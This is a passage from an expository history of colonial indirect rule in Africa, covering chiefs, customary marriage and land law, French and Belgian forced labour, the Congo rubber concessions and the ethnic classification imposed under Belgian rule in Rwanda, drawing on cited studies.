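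A woman needed her guardian's help to bring a divorce case, but if the court found her at fault, her father had to return some or all of the *lobolo*, the cattle her husband's family had given for her. Some fathers therefore refused to help and sent their daughters back to husbands who mistreated them. The Code also allowed a husband to chastise his wife, which made ill-treatment harder to prove. A woman who obtained a divorce lost guardianship of her children.

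Fathers and husbands gained the most from these rules. The rules also gave officials one man in each household to hold responsible for its members and taxes. Chiefs gained less, because magistrates and other British officials took over much of their judicial work.

### Southern Rhodesia: adultery becomes a crime

In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, early colonial law gave women more choice. The Native Marriages Ordinance of 1901 required the bride's consent. Young women who wanted to escape husbands chosen by their families went to mission stations or to the native commissioners, the white officials who ran African districts. Others left for the towns and mines.

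Fathers and husbands complained that the government was weakening their authority. Officials who wanted men to leave home to work for Europeans took these complaints seriously, since a man might be reluctant to go if he thought his wife would leave while he was away. In 1916 the government made adultery by a married African woman a crime for both her and her lover, but a married man who slept with an unmarried woman committed no offence.

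Under earlier custom, a husband had usually sought compensation from his wife's lover. The new law added a criminal penalty, which the colonial state enforced against both the lover and the wife. Husbands could now threaten their wives with prosecution, and fathers were less likely to face demands to return bridewealth. Employers could expect a steadier supply of workers. The law also gave some support to chiefs' authority over families, although native commissioners rather than chiefs tried the criminal cases.

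Officials often described women who lived independently as immoral. Diana Jeater's study of Southern Rhodesia, *Marriage, Perversion and Power* (1993), shows why historians should separate these accusations from the women's actual activities, which often consisted of earning a living. A woman who sold beer or vegetables in town might be no more promiscuous than her neighbours, but neither her father nor her husband controlled her income.

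### Asante: the arrests of unmarried women

The Asante chiefs in the Gold Coast had more freedom than most chiefs, and between 1929 and 1932 some of them used it to force women to marry. In *Rounding up Spinsters* (1996), Jean Allman pieced together these events from officials' letters, court records and interviews with women who remembered them.

Chiefs ordered the arrest of every unmarried woman over fifteen. A woman stayed in detention until she named a man she would marry, and he then had to pay for her release. If he agreed to marry her, he also gave her parents a small marriage fee and a bottle of gin. If he refused, the chief could imprison him or fine him up to £5. Day labourers in the 1930s earned about one shilling and sixpence a day, so the maximum fine was more than two months' pay.

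Allman found written evidence of arrests in six places. Only one woman, Afua Fom, told her directly that she had been arrested. Fom remembered seeing about sixty captives in the town of Effiduasi, and thought there were more because the chief's men also searched the farms. In a passage of Allman's article quoted by GhanaWeb, Fom said the men arrested the town's unmarried women and "just dumped" them into a room.

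The chief of Mansu Nkwanta said he was trying to prevent venereal disease. The chief of Bekwai said men could no longer afford marriage payments. Chiefs also complained that women were refusing to marry, but Allman could find no figures to test this. One woman remembered that women had outnumbered men, but the censuses do not support her. Allman suspects that young men were marrying later because they found it harder than their fathers had to make money from cocoa.

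She thinks the main cause was a struggle over women's work. Wives had supplied much of the labour on the first cocoa farms, but by the 1920s many were starting farms or trading for themselves. They had good reason, because Asante inheritance passes through the mother's family, so a man's farm normally went to his maternal relatives and not to the wife who had worked on it. *I will not eat stone*, Allman and Tashjian's history of women in colonial Asante, has a chapter called "Serving a Man Is Wasted Labor". Afua Fom of Effiduasi recalled that women could then earn money faster than men. Another Effiduasi woman later planted a cocoa farm on land from her grandfather.

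The arrests brought chiefs release fees and fines, and let them show that they still controlled women. Effiduasi's chief may have needed to show this because the queen mother and elders brought charges to remove him in 1931, though Allman could not establish a link. Parents received a marriage payment, and some men gained wives. By July 1932, more than two years after the arrests began, senior British officials were exchanging letters about them. Leaving marriage to the chiefs had saved these officials the trouble of policing it.

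A bottle of gin and a payment to the parents were familiar parts of an Asante marriage. R. S. Rattray, the government anthropologist, had described similar gifts in the 1920s. But families had negotiated those marriages, while the chiefs used detention to force a decision. The episode supports both sides of the invention debate, since the chiefs relied on known customs but gave themselves a new power over them.

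Women also used the courts. In 1940, Ama Manu brought a case against Kwasi Buo in one of Asante's native courts, which Allman uses, among other records, to show how ideas of marriage were changing. Elsewhere, a wife who lost before the elders could try a mission, a magistrate or a district officer. Some women could get around the elders' ruling this way, but they needed a sympathetic official within reach and, in places like Natal, a guardian willing to help.

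### Who could inherit in South Africa?

The Bhe case is a modern example of a custom that had become fixed in law. Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter, died in October 2002 without a will. He had lived with Ms Bhe, a domestic worker, and supported her and their two daughters. He left a temporary shelter and its plot in Khayelitsha, Cape Town, and materials for a house he had planned to build.

Under the Black Administration Act of 1927 and its regulations, such an estate went to the heir determined by "Black law and custom". The local magistrate took this to mean the nearest male relative and appointed Mgolombane's father, who lived far away in the Eastern Cape. The father planned to sell the property to pay for the funeral, which would have left the children without a home.

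Langa explained that the old rule had made more sense when families lived together. The heir took over the household's property but also had to support its dependants. In a modern city, he could take the property and leave them with nothing, and a poor widow could rarely afford to enforce his duties. The courts had preserved the heir's right to inherit much more effectively than his obligation to provide support.

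The judgment distinguishes this "official" customary law from the "living" law that people follow. South Africa's Law Reform Commission had found that widows often took over their husbands' land, especially if they had young children, and that the youngest son sometimes inherited instead of the eldest. But magistrates continued to apply the official rule.

The court struck down the relevant part of the 1927 Act and the rule of male inheritance as it applied to property. It placed these estates under the Intestate Succession Act, the ordinary law for people who die without a will. According to ESCR-Net's *Bhe v. Magistrate Khayelitsha & Ors*, widows could now inherit, and so could sons and daughters, whether or not their parents had married. The court also made arrangements for the estates of men with more than one wife.

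In *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004), Justice Sandile Ngcobo partly dissented because he wanted to develop the customary rule so that women could inherit under it. *To Develop or Not to Develop the Customary Law* discusses the majority's decision not to do this. Langa, writing for the majority, saw no single living law to put in the rule's place because families had adapted it in different ways. His solution protected the daughters at once, but it replaced much of customary inheritance with a statute from a different legal tradition.

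### How "communal" land strengthened chiefs

Officials in much of British Africa adopted Rayner's view that Africans held land under "communal tenure", in which land belonged to the community and the chief held it in trust and allotted it. A family could farm its plot and usually pass it on, but could not sell it or use it as security for a loan. Earlier arrangements had varied more. The family that cleared a field often had strong rights to it, while a chief might have a say mainly over unused land or whether strangers could settle.

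The new doctrine made the chief more important because anyone who needed land had to stay on good terms with him. He could favour his supporters and demand payments from newcomers, and his opponents had no title deeds to support their claims. This suited officials, who wanted chiefs to have influence. Many officials also feared that individual owners would borrow too much and lose their farms to moneylenders.

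Communal ownership could also protect Africans from the government. In the 1921 Privy Council case, a Lagos chief, Amodu Tijani, won full compensation for land the government had taken, because the judges accepted that his community owned it. The protection was weaker where there were white settlers. Berry describes how officials in Kenya defended African reserves as a safeguard against dispossession, although the reserves also limited how much land Africans had and pushed them to work on European farms.

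Many farmers ignored or challenged the official view. In *The Migrant Cocoa-Farmers of Southern Ghana* (1963), Polly Hill showed that cocoa farmers had been buying forest land from chiefs since the 1890s, often in groups that divided a large purchase among their members. In central Kenya, Kikuyu families told a land commission in the early 1930s that their land belonged to particular lineages, not to the tribe as a whole. In Northern Rhodesia, officials repeatedly tried to keep Bemba villagers in large settlements under powerful chiefs, but the villagers kept moving away. When the government moved people into reserves in the 1930s, overcrowding damaged the soil so quickly that the government had to resettle many of them within a few years.

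The British sometimes granted private land rather than insisting on communal ownership. Under an agreement of 1900, they gave chiefs and other leading men in Buganda private estates, and ordinary farmers became their tenants. Chiefs could therefore gain power over farmers through private ownership as well as through custom. Protests by tenants and by clan heads who had lost land led to a colonial law in 1927 that limited rents.

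### Chiefs' land powers today

Abdulaziz Shifa, in *Colonial Rule and the Power of Chiefs over Land Resources* (2025), used detailed local data on who allocates land to compare former British and French colonies and see whether these powers had lasted. Shifa found that chiefs have more authority over land in English-speaking African countries than in French-speaking ones.

The British and French colonised places with different climates, crops and political traditions, so a simple comparison of countries could be misleading. Shifa therefore also compared places near the borders between English-speaking and French-speaking countries. People on either side often have similar land and a similar precolonial history, so a sudden difference at the border is more likely to come from what governments did. The gap remained in this comparison, and it was larger where British rule had been more indirect,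 as one would expect if indirect rule had helped to cause it.

The countries on either side of a border have also had different governments since independence, so comparing them cannot completely isolate the effect of colonial rule. Shifa found a larger effect where the state now formally recognises chiefs, which suggests that decisions made after independence preserved or widened the colonial difference.

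Kate Baldwin (2011), in *When politicians cede control of resources*, gives more weight to those later decisions. Using data on about 180 regions in Africa, she found that history and geography did not fully explain where chiefs controlled land. Chiefs had more responsibility for land where they could deliver the votes of ethnic groups with no firm political allegiance. Governments also often changed land law to give chiefs more power when they expected competitive elections. Baldwin rejects the idea that chiefs' powers are just a colonial leftover that weak states have failed to remove. But politicians bargain for a chief's support only if he has followers, and in many former British colonies, decades of allotting land had helped chiefs keep theirs.

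## How did France and Belgium draw taxes and labour through chiefs?

Chiefs in French Africa had less power over land than those in British Africa, but French officials still relied on them to collect taxes and find workers. In French West Africa, a federation of colonies that stretched from Senegal to Niger, a French *commandant* governed each district. He supervised canton chiefs, who were each responsible for a group of villages and their chiefs.

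The canton was often a French creation. Crowder pointed out that cantons frequently cut across older political boundaries, and that the French tended to choose chiefs for their loyalty or education. Some canton chiefs came from old ruling families, but others were former soldiers, interpreters or clerks. In 1917 the governor-general, Joost van Vollenhoven, told his officials that only the commandant commanded in a district and that the chief was merely his instrument. In Senegal, however, Gueyap Kounga (2026) notes in *The Long-Term Effects of British and French Colonization in Africa on Trust* that the French reached an accommodation with Muslim religious leaders, the marabouts, that was closer to indirect rule.

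Chiefs had strong reasons to obey the commandant. Colonial governments in Africa paid them either a salary or a percentage of what they collected, according to *Financing the African Colonial State* (van Waijenburg, 2015). Officials could punish chiefs who fell short, with penalties ranging from a steep fine to dismissal.

### What the chiefs had to deliver

Cogneau's slides on French West Africa, *Head and Blood (Taxes)*, list three taxes: the head tax, a "blood" tax of army recruits and a "sweat" tax of labour. In many districts chiefs also had to make villagers grow cotton or other crops for sale.

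Much of the "sweat" tax was *prestations*, days of unpaid labour owed each year to the administration. A decree of November 1912 imposed them on healthy adult men in French West Africa, and French Equatorial Africa adopted a similar system in 1915. The men mainly built and repaired roads and telegraph lines. They were supposed to work within five kilometres of home or receive rations if they had to go further. They were also supposed to be free during the busy farming season. Local French administrators usually set the number of days. At first, only Europeans and a few Africans whom the French considered "civilised" could pay money instead. Officials extended this right in the 1920s, but few Africans used it.

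Mamdani, whom van Waijenburg quotes, explains that villagers could end up working longer than the rules allowed because the administration taxed each canton according to its registered population. Suppose a canton had 1,000 men on its register, each owing ten days, but 200 had died or moved away. It still owed 10,000 days, so the remaining 800 men had to work twelve and a half days each. A chief who reported that people had left was asking the commandant to accept less from him.

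Chiefs also had to supply workers for distant projects, usually for six months to a year at wages below the market rate. Most men owed prestations, but the chief chose who filled the quota of distant workers. He could spare the sons of influential families and send slaves or their descendants. The historian Martin Klein estimated that about half of Guinea's people were still slaves in the early 1900s, so a chief had many people he could send without offending anyone important. This choice could give a canton chief great power over his villagers, even though the commandant could dismiss him.

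The system brought in most of what the French asked for. In *Enforcing Colonial Rule*, Cogneau and Mo (2024) studied taxation and conscription in French West Africa using district records from 1919 to 1949. About 80 per cent of the people who owed head tax paid it, and the army consistently met its recruitment targets, although many men tried to avoid service. But Cogneau and Mo also found that sharp tax increases led to more protests, and that the authorities moderated rates in times of crisis.

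### The *indigénat* and the disobedient chief

The *indigénat*, a code that let French officials punish African subjects without trial, could be used against anyone who refused to work or pay tax. In French West Africa, a commandant could ordinarily impose up to fifteen days in prison and a fine of up to 100 francs. The political scientist Crawford Young, whom van Waijenburg quotes, described the early commandants' authority as "unrestricted" and "arbitrary", limited only by their ability to enforce it. Nobody knows how often they abused this power, because punishment without trial left little evidence.

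The code made the chief's job easier, because he could report a man who would not work and the commandant could jail the man the same day. It also made the job more dangerous, because the commandant would hold the chief responsible if the whole canton fell short. A chief who wanted to protect his people did better to delay, plead poverty or hide young men from the recruiters than to refuse openly.

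*State Disengagement* (2020), a study of French West Africa, suggests that this sort of disobedience sometimes worked. In districts where chiefs disobeyed, mostly without violence, the government collected less from Africans in taxes and fees, but it also invested less in public works. The study concludes that the state was too weak either to punish these districts with higher taxes or to win them over with spending, so it withdrew. A remote or poor district might have had low taxes and little investment whatever its chiefs did, so it is hard to be certain how much their disobedience contributed.

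### What unpaid labour was worth

The prestations do not appear as revenue in colonial budgets because no money changed hands. Van Waijenburg estimated what French governments would have had to pay for the same work. She gathered data on 15 colonies between 1913 and 1937, and made the calculation in four steps:

1. She assumed that a fifth of the population were healthy men of working age.
2. She multiplied this number by the average days of labour that each man officially owed that year.
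3. She multiplied the result by the average daily wage of an unskilled worker, using government pay lists covering more than 58,000 workers.
4. She compared the total with the revenue that the colony raised in cash.

In a hypothetical colony of one million people, 200,000 men each working ten days unpaid would supply two million days of labour, worth two million francs at one franc a day. If the colony raised five million francs in cash, this labour would add 40 per cent to that amount.

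The table gives some of her results from the 2015 working paper.

| Value of prestations as a share of cash revenue | 1913 or 1915 | 1920 | 1929 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oubangui-Chari (now the Central African Republic) | 142% | 58% | 16% | 41% |
| Chad | 97% | 31% | 29% | 51% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 50% | 24% | 11% | 21% |
| French Soudan (now Mali) | 42% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| Dahomey (now Benin) | 21% | 14% | 18% | 47% |
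| Madagascar | 12% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Senegal | No data | 12% | 6% | 21% |

Unpaid labour mattered most where the government raised little cash, as in Oubangui-Chari and Chad. Its share fell in most colonies during the 1920s as cash revenue grew, but had risen again in many by 1934.

The published version, *Financing the African Colonial State* (2018), concludes that labour taxes were the largest component of early colonial budgets in most places. This is plausible because cash revenue came from several sources, so labour worth half the cash total could still exceed any one of them. The working paper also claims that in most cases the labour was worth far more than all the cash revenue, but its own figures do not support this. Of the eleven colonies with figures for 1913 or 1915, only Oubangui-Chari had labour worth more than its cash revenue.

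Van Waijenburg describes her estimates as a conservative lower bound in *Fiscal capacity and forced labor*, a shorter account of the research. She assumed that everyone worked the full number of days. Some men deserted, but officials also demanded far more than the rules allowed. In the mid-1930s the official figure for French West Africa was about eight days a year, but according to one report from the time, most men worked thirty to forty. In 1914 an official in Côte d'Ivoire wrote that some people had worked for several months without a break and neglected their crops, and that famine had followed. Marcel de Coppet, who became governor-general in the late 1930s, toured the federation and found violations "constantly and everywhere", including women and children at work.

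She checked her method against fourteen annual totals that officials recorded for individual colonies. Her estimates were about 8 per cent too low overall, but individual errors were much larger. For French Soudan in 1916 she estimated 5 million days, while officials recorded 8.9 million. For Dahomey in 1914 her figure was 30 per cent too high. Her results are therefore a better guide to the overall size of the burden than to the exact figure for any one colony.

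### The Congo-Océan railway

The prestations were too short and too local for building a railway. Between 1922 and 1934 the French built a line of about 500 kilometres from Brazzaville, on the Congo River, to the Atlantic at Pointe-Noire, largely with conscripted workers. They wanted their own route to the sea to stop depending on the railway in the neighbouring Belgian Congo.

Recruiters took many men from the Sara people of southern Chad, hundreds of kilometres away, because French officials thought them docile and strong. The workers cut through swamp, forest and mountains, where rockfalls and mudslides were common. Until the early 1930s they had little medical care and not enough food.

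Van Waijenburg cites an estimate by the geographer Gilles Sautter that more than 14,000 of about 127,000 recruits died, or roughly one in nine. In 1929, five years before the line was finished, the French journalist Albert Londres reported 17,000 deaths. A count based on camp records would leave out men who died on the journey, after deserting or after returning home, so the true figure may well be higher. In 2014 the Representative Council of Black Associations, a French campaign group, called on France to pay reparations for the deaths.

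More men volunteered to work on the railway once pay and conditions improved. This was evidence against the claim, popular among officials, that workers were scarce because Africans were lazy.

### How forced labour ended in French Africa

In 1930 the International Labour Organization (ILO), founded after the First World War to set labour standards, adopted a convention against forced labour. The convention banned forced labour for private employers but allowed up to sixty days a year of compulsory local work. It also required governments to use volunteers for most large projects far from workers' homes.

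France did not ratify the convention until 1937, and meanwhile used army conscription to get around it. From the late 1920s, officials in French Soudan could send men the army had not chosen as soldiers to work on public projects for up to three years. More than 50,000 of them served on the Office du Niger, a huge cotton irrigation scheme, between 1928 and 1946. They worked nine hours a day, six days a week, for about half the normal unskilled wage. Some men volunteered for the army to avoid this work.

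France abolished forced labour after the Second World War, when Africans in its colonies elected deputies to the assembly writing a new French constitution. One of them was Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire, a canton chief who also grew coffee and cocoa. He led a union of African planters, who resented the administration for sending forced workers to their European competitors. The law, passed in April 1946, is named after him. France abolished the *indigénat* the same year, so commandants lost both the labour quota and their quickest way of enforcing it. Canton chiefs stayed in office and kept collecting taxes.

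### Rubber and hostages in the Congo Free State

In the Congo Free State, companies went much further in using village leaders to extract labour. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the territory as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. In 1891 and 1892 he declared the land and its raw materials state property, then granted large areas to private companies. The invention of the pneumatic tyre had just made wild rubber valuable.

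*Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) covers two northern concessions, Abir and Anversoise, which operated from 1892 to 1906. Leopold held a majority stake in both. One or two European agents ran each company post. They counted the men in the surrounding villages and required each to bring in about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks as a tax. Around Baringa, in the Abir concession, men spent about ten days out of every fourteen looking for rubber vines in the forest.

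Armed sentries enforced the quotas. A new post had between 25 and 80 riflemen, and the company stationed another 65 to 100 men with older guns in the villages. It recruited them from elsewhere in the Congo so that they would be willing to use violence. Sentries had to bring back a human hand for every bullet they fired, to show that they had not wasted ammunition. They held people's relatives hostage until the rubber arrived, and whipped, burned and killed people who missed their quotas.

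The company also took chiefs hostage. In July 1902 it imprisoned 44 of them in the villages around a single post. Sentries killed or replaced chiefs who would not cooperate. Each village had a head sentry, called a *kapita*, who surrounded himself with bodyguards and made the heads of leading families carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves. Some sentries began to settle disputes in place of these men, and took their wives and daughters. In Lingala, a language of the region, *kapita* is now a word for "chief".

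The vines were nearly exhausted by 1905, and reports of the violence had caused an outcry in Europe. The two companies left in 1906, and Belgium took over the colony in 1908. Historians have estimated that about 10 million people, or half the Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920. The figure is very rough, because nobody had counted the population in 1880, and it includes deaths from famine and disease as well as killings.

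### What the concessions left behind

The companies received their territory before Europeans had explored much of it, so the contracts used river basins as boundaries. This let Lowes and Montero compare villages just inside and just outside the boundaries. The villages had similar rainfall, soil and access to rivers and, so far as the limited records show, similar populations and political institutions before the concessions.

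Lowes and Montero used household surveys from 2007 and 2014 to compare people within 100 kilometres of the border and estimate the gap at the border itself.

| Outcome | People inside the old concessions |
|---|---|
| Education | 1.4 fewer years, where the average was about five |
| Literacy | 15 percentage points lower |
| Wealth | About 26 per cent lower |
| Height for age, women and children | About 9 percentile points lower |

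These estimates are imprecise. The gap in education could plausibly be anywhere from about two months to more than two and a half years. But Lowes and Montero found similar gaps when they narrowed the area or changed the statistical method, and the gaps were larger than those at the edges of most other major river basins in the country. Younger people showed no sign of catching up. The main uncertainty is migration during the rubber years, for which no figures exist. If the most capable people fled across the line, their departure could explain part of the gap.

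Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the Anversoise border, to find out why such a short period still mattered. Belgian officials founded the town in the 1920s, so its people come from villages on both sides of the border. Respondents described how their ancestral village chose its chief and what he did.

Chiefs inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to be elected, and more likely to inherit their position. They also took less responsibility for roads, schools and settling disputes. There is no clear evidence that people from the concessions respected their chiefs less, so lack of respect probably does not explain the poorer services.

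Lowes and Montero suggest that the rubber regime and later officials turned favoured families into permanent ruling lineages. But ethnographic records show that headmen both inside and outside the concession areas had usually inherited their posts before the concessions began. Perhaps villages outside later adopted elections, while entrenched families inside prevented them. The survey cannot show when the two areas diverged.

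People whose families came from the concessions trusted others more, although Lowes and Montero had expected the violence to destroy trust. The difference was statistically significant only in the wider sample of people with origins within 100 kilometres of the border. In both that sample and the narrower one, people from the concessions felt closer to others and were more likely to say that income should be shared.

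Two experiments gave more mixed results. In the first, participants received some money and could give part of it to a stranger, and those from the concessions gave no more than the others. In the second, a stranger earned money by tapping dots on a tablet, and the participant decided how much of it to take. People from the concessions took about five percentage points more. Lowes and Montero read this as a sign that they favoured redistribution, but taking more of someone else's earnings could also be self-interest.

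They explain the greater trust as a response to bad government. When chiefs could no longer protect anyone, villagers had to rely on each other, and this mutual help may have made it easier for bad chiefs to stay in office. The data are consistent with this but do not test it directly. Among people in Gemena whose parents or earlier ancestors had migrated there, the gaps in education and income disappeared, although the differences in attitudes remained. So the villages, with their chiefs and few public services, seem to limit education and income more than the attitudes do.

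The comparison also understates the damage, because people just outside the concessions suffered colonial violence too. It measures the effect of having suffered more.

### Chiefdoms and compulsory crops after 1908

Belgium ended the rubber regime but continued to use chiefs. A 1910 decree divided rural Congolese among chiefdoms, and the state gave each chief a medal as proof of office. Officials recognised thousands of chiefdoms, many too small to be useful, and later merged the smaller ones into "sectors", each with a chief, a court and a treasury. A 1933 decree made this the general system. On paper, the result looked more like British indirect rule, but the sector was often a new unit whose chief Belgian officials had picked.

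The chiefs' most unpopular task was to enforce compulsory farming. From 1917 officials in the Belgian Congo could make villagers spend up to 60 days a year growing crops the government chose, and during the Second World War the government raised the limit to 120 days. In many areas the crop was cotton, which farmers had to sell to a company with a local monopoly at a price fixed by the government. An agricultural officer set the area to plant, the chief divided it among households, and people who neglected their plots risked a fine or prison. Chiefs often received a bonus that depended on the harvest.

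This was far less murderous than the hunt for rubber, and farmers received some money. But villagers still received their quota through the chief and had no part in setting it. Belgium also governed neighbouring Rwanda through chiefs, with different consequences.

### How different were the British colonies?

British officials also used forced labour. The warrant chiefs of southeastern Nigeria had to supply porters and road workers. In 1927 the government of Tanganyika told the ILO that it had recruited 33,097 porters, including men who had not paid their taxes. In Van Waijenburg's figures for compulsory labour, Britain is not clearly below the others.

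| Colonial power | Days of compulsory labour a year |
|---|---|
| France (West Africa, mid-1930s) | About 8 officially; 30–40 according to one report |
| Britain | 30–60 |
| Belgium | 45–60 |
| Portugal | 60 |

The number of days men had to work is a poor guide to how harsh a system was, because it does not show how many men officials called out, what they paid them or what happened to those who refused. Britain's record on these points was generally better. British governments increasingly paid compulsory workers during the 1920s, and Britain ratified the ILO convention soon after its adoption. It also had no code as sweeping as the *indigénat*. But it made only selective changes to comply with the convention, and it used forced labour more heavily again during the Second World War.

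Gueyap Kounga therefore treats the contrast between British and French rule as only a tendency, and suggests that collecting taxes and recruiting labour for the French left chiefs with a lasting stigma. Many Africans at the time did see a difference, and every year thousands left the French colonies to work on the cocoa farms of the Gold Coast, partly for the higher wages and partly to escape forced labour. Their chiefs then had to find the same number of workers from fewer people.

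## How did Belgian rule through Tutsi chiefs change Rwanda?

Belgium created many of the Congo's chiefdoms, but in Rwanda it took over a working kingdom. The king, or *mwami*, ruled with the help of nobles, mostly from the Tutsi minority. Germany had governed through the king since the late 1890s with very few officers. Belgian troops drove the Germans out in 1916, and Belgium then administered Rwanda under the supervision of the League of Nations. It kept the king and relied on chiefs, but changed who could be a chief and how much power a chief had.

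### Hutu, Tutsi and Twa before Belgian rule

Rwandans belonged to one of three groups, which they inherited from their fathers. Most were Hutu, who mainly farmed. The Tutsi were more likely to keep cattle, and the tiny Twa minority hunted or made pots. Takeuchi notes in *'Twin Countries' with Contrasting Institutions* that all three share a language and the same religions.

The words "Hutu" and "Tutsi" also described a person's standing. Vervust (2012), in *The Relative Importance of Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda*, used Belgian and missionary archives to study how people used them. In 1922 King Musinga imprisoned a minor chief for protecting thieves, and swore to give him a hoe on his release so he could farm "like a common muhutu" (the singular of Hutu). A rich man from a Hutu family could count as Tutsi in one setting and Hutu in another. If the family kept its wealth, it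 might become fully Tutsi after several generations, and a Tutsi family that lost its cattle could move the other way.

An old courtier told the missionary Peter Schumacher about a poor man who entered his service, received a cow and built up a herd, so that his children became "important and distinguished people". The story shows that a servant could become wealthy, but nobody recorded how often this happened, and a courtier had good reason to remember patrons as generous.

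In much of the central kingdom, several chiefs shared authority over the same hill. One, sometimes a Hutu, allotted farmland and collected a share of the crops. Another controlled the pastures, and a third recruited men for the king's army. The king benefited because the chiefs watched and informed on each other. A farmer whose land chief demanded too much could ask one of the others for protection.

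King Rwabugiri, who ruled from about 1860 to 1895, made life harder for farmers. He conquered new regions, took control of land that had belonged to local families, and imposed *uburetwa*, unpaid labour that people owed a chief in return for access to their fields. Only Hutu had to do this work, and even a Tutsi who owned no more than his Hutu neighbour was exempt.

Royal power was still uneven. Farmers in the north often refused to pay the king's tax collectors. Even in central Rwanda, the people of Save once attacked King Rwabugiri as he travelled through, because some of his Twa followers had seized a goat.

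### One chief for each area

In 1905 Catholic missionaries at Nyundo correctly predicted that a colonial tax would increase the power of the Tutsi rulers instead of reducing it. Belgium introduced its own head tax in 1917 and made the chiefs collect it. Chiefs who expected violence from Belgian officials had good reason to be hard on their own people. In 1920 an official named Hanard demanded a set number of taxpayers from the hills around the mission at Mibirizi. When a minor chief called Alfredi said he did not own a franc, Hanard had him beaten with about twenty strokes and kicked him in the chest. Alfredi then brought in thirteen men who paid.

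Linden's *The White Fathers' Mission in Rwanda 1900-1932* describes how the Belgians were at first unsure whether to keep the Tutsi chiefs, then settled on ruling through a Tutsi elite. Léon Classe, the head of the Catholic mission, pressed them to do so, warning in 1930 that removing the Tutsi chiefs would lead to anarchy and communism.

In 1926 the Belgian Resident, Georges Mortehan, began merging the separate offices on each hill. Over about the next five years, the administration combined scattered holdings into compact chiefdoms, divided into subchiefdoms. It dismissed Hutu chiefs and gave most of their posts to Tutsi. It also extended the system to regions that had largely governed themselves, including the small Hutu kingdoms of Bukunzi and Busozo, which Belgian troops had subdued in the mid-1920s. Lugard had also grouped scattered villages into compact districts in northern Nigeria,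 but the Rwandan reforms, unlike his, left most farmers without a second chief on the hill to appeal to.

A single chief now allotted a farmer's land, controlled his grazing, collected the Belgian tax and chose men for roadwork. He often judged disputes too. A farmer who complained about his chief to a Belgian officer might have to keep living under that chief.

The Belgians reduced the number of days of work that a chief could demand as uburetwa, but they required those days from each man individually, whereas the members of a lineage had previously shared the duty. The total work owed could therefore increase. For example, a lineage of ten men that owed two days in every five, and sent one man at a time, would provide 146 days of work a year. If officials cut the duty to one day in seven but required it from each of the ten men, the total would rise to about 520 days.

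The government added its own demands. In 1928 the administrator of Mulera, in the north, wrote that every able-bodied man owed fifteen days of work a year, recorded on a personal card. Villagers also had to plant certain crops, as in the Belgian Congo. Newbury argued in *The Cohesion of Oppression* (1988, quoted in Vervust) that these duties made the chiefs more oppressive and marked out those who bore them as Hutu.

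Tutsi were not always exempt from labour. The rule in Mulera covered both Hutu and Tutsi, and its author hoped to make some of the nobles work. In 1931 chiefs in Gabiro, in the east, kept asking whether Tutsi and cattle owners had to work for the government. The administrator there preferred to let anyone who could afford it pay for a substitute. He compared this to Belgium before 1910, when rich men could buy their way out of military service. A Tutsi without money would have gained little from this.

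### A new king and a school for chiefs

Musinga lost power steadily under the Belgians, who from 1923 would not let him appoint chiefs without the Resident's approval. He also resisted the missionaries and, according to Ramapo College's *The Last Kings of Rwanda and the Genocide*, refused baptism. In November 1931 Belgium deposed him, sent him into exile and put his son Rudahigwa on the throne, without involving the court ritual specialists who by custom managed the succession. Many nobles had already begun to join the Church, and more followed once it was clear that the government favoured Catholics.

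The administration also made schooling a qualification for chiefs. Its main secondary school, at Astrida (now Huye), trained chiefs' sons, clerks and medical assistants. According to René Lemarchand's *Rwanda and Burundi* (1970), the school had 45 Tutsi and 9 Hutu pupils in 1932, and 46 Tutsi and 3 Hutu in 1945. Hutu could attend Catholic seminaries, which produced several later Hutu leaders, but a seminary education did not lead to a chief's post.

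By 1959, 43 of Rwanda's 45 chiefs and 549 of its 559 subchiefs were Tutsi, according to Gérard Prunier's history *The Rwanda Crisis* (1995). In a census three years earlier, Tutsi had made up 16.59 per cent of the population. A Belgian report of 1956, cited in the African political economy journal ROAPE, put the total population at 2,374,000, so there were roughly 394,000 Tutsi, and only about one in 670 was a chief or subchief. Philippe Leurquin's research in the mid-1950s found no significant difference between rural Hutu and Tutsi in income or access to food.

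### Who wrote down who was Tutsi?

Belgian officials often treated all Tutsi as nobles. A prison regulation required them to separate Tutsi from Hutu, and in 1926 the prison at Rubengera gave Tutsi full-cream milk and everyone else skimmed milk. The same assumption could cost poor Tutsi money. When Hanard collected tax at Mibirizi, he expected five francs from the Tutsi who worked at the mission and two from their Hutu colleagues.

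In 1931 the administration began to register men and their families on cards with the choices "Mututsi Muhutu Mutwa" printed under "race". People also received identity booklets that repeated the information. It is not clear when the booklets began. The Rwandan commemoration site Kwibuka's *1 January 1932* gives that date, but Vervust found scholars who said 1926, 1933–34 and 1935. A model of the booklet appeared in the official bulletin in 1944. Women had no booklet of their own and were listed in a husband's or guardian's.

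According to a popular story, the Belgians classified anyone with ten or more cows as Tutsi and everyone else as Hutu. The number ten appears in colonial records, but for other purposes.

| Date and place | Use of the number of cattle |
|---|---|
| 1920, Rwanda | Men with five or more paid extra tax |
| 1921, Rwanda | The threshold for extra tax rose to ten |
| 1925, Shangugu | "Taxable" Tutsi were those with more than five |
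| 1927, Mulera | A court could hear cases worth up to ten cattle |
| 1938, Rwanda | "Rich Tutsi" with at least ten could pay to avoid uburetwa |

From 1926 the government taxed each animal, so the tax threshold disappeared before the registration cards came in. Surveys of individual hills in the late 1920s provide more direct evidence against the story, because they list Tutsi with three or five cattle and Hutu with ten, eighteen and forty. Only some of these surveys survive, and an official somewhere may have used cattle to settle a doubtful case. But Vervust found no sign of a general rule, and suggests that people later confused the cattle tax with the registration of race because the same booklet recorded both.

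In practice, officials usually relied on what people said they were and what the subchiefs taking the census would accept. In 1936 the recorded Tutsi share in Nyanza, the royal district, fell by nearly two percentage points in a year, to about 10.5 per cent. The administrator explained that nobles had pushed families "of dubious origins" into the Hutu category. In 1953 another official complained that newly rich Hutu around Astrida had declared themselves Tutsi. So Rwandans did much of the classifying themselves, but the Belgians made them choose a single category and wrote it down. People in outlying regions who had never thought of themselves as Hutu or Tutsi also had to choose.

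### The revolution of 1959

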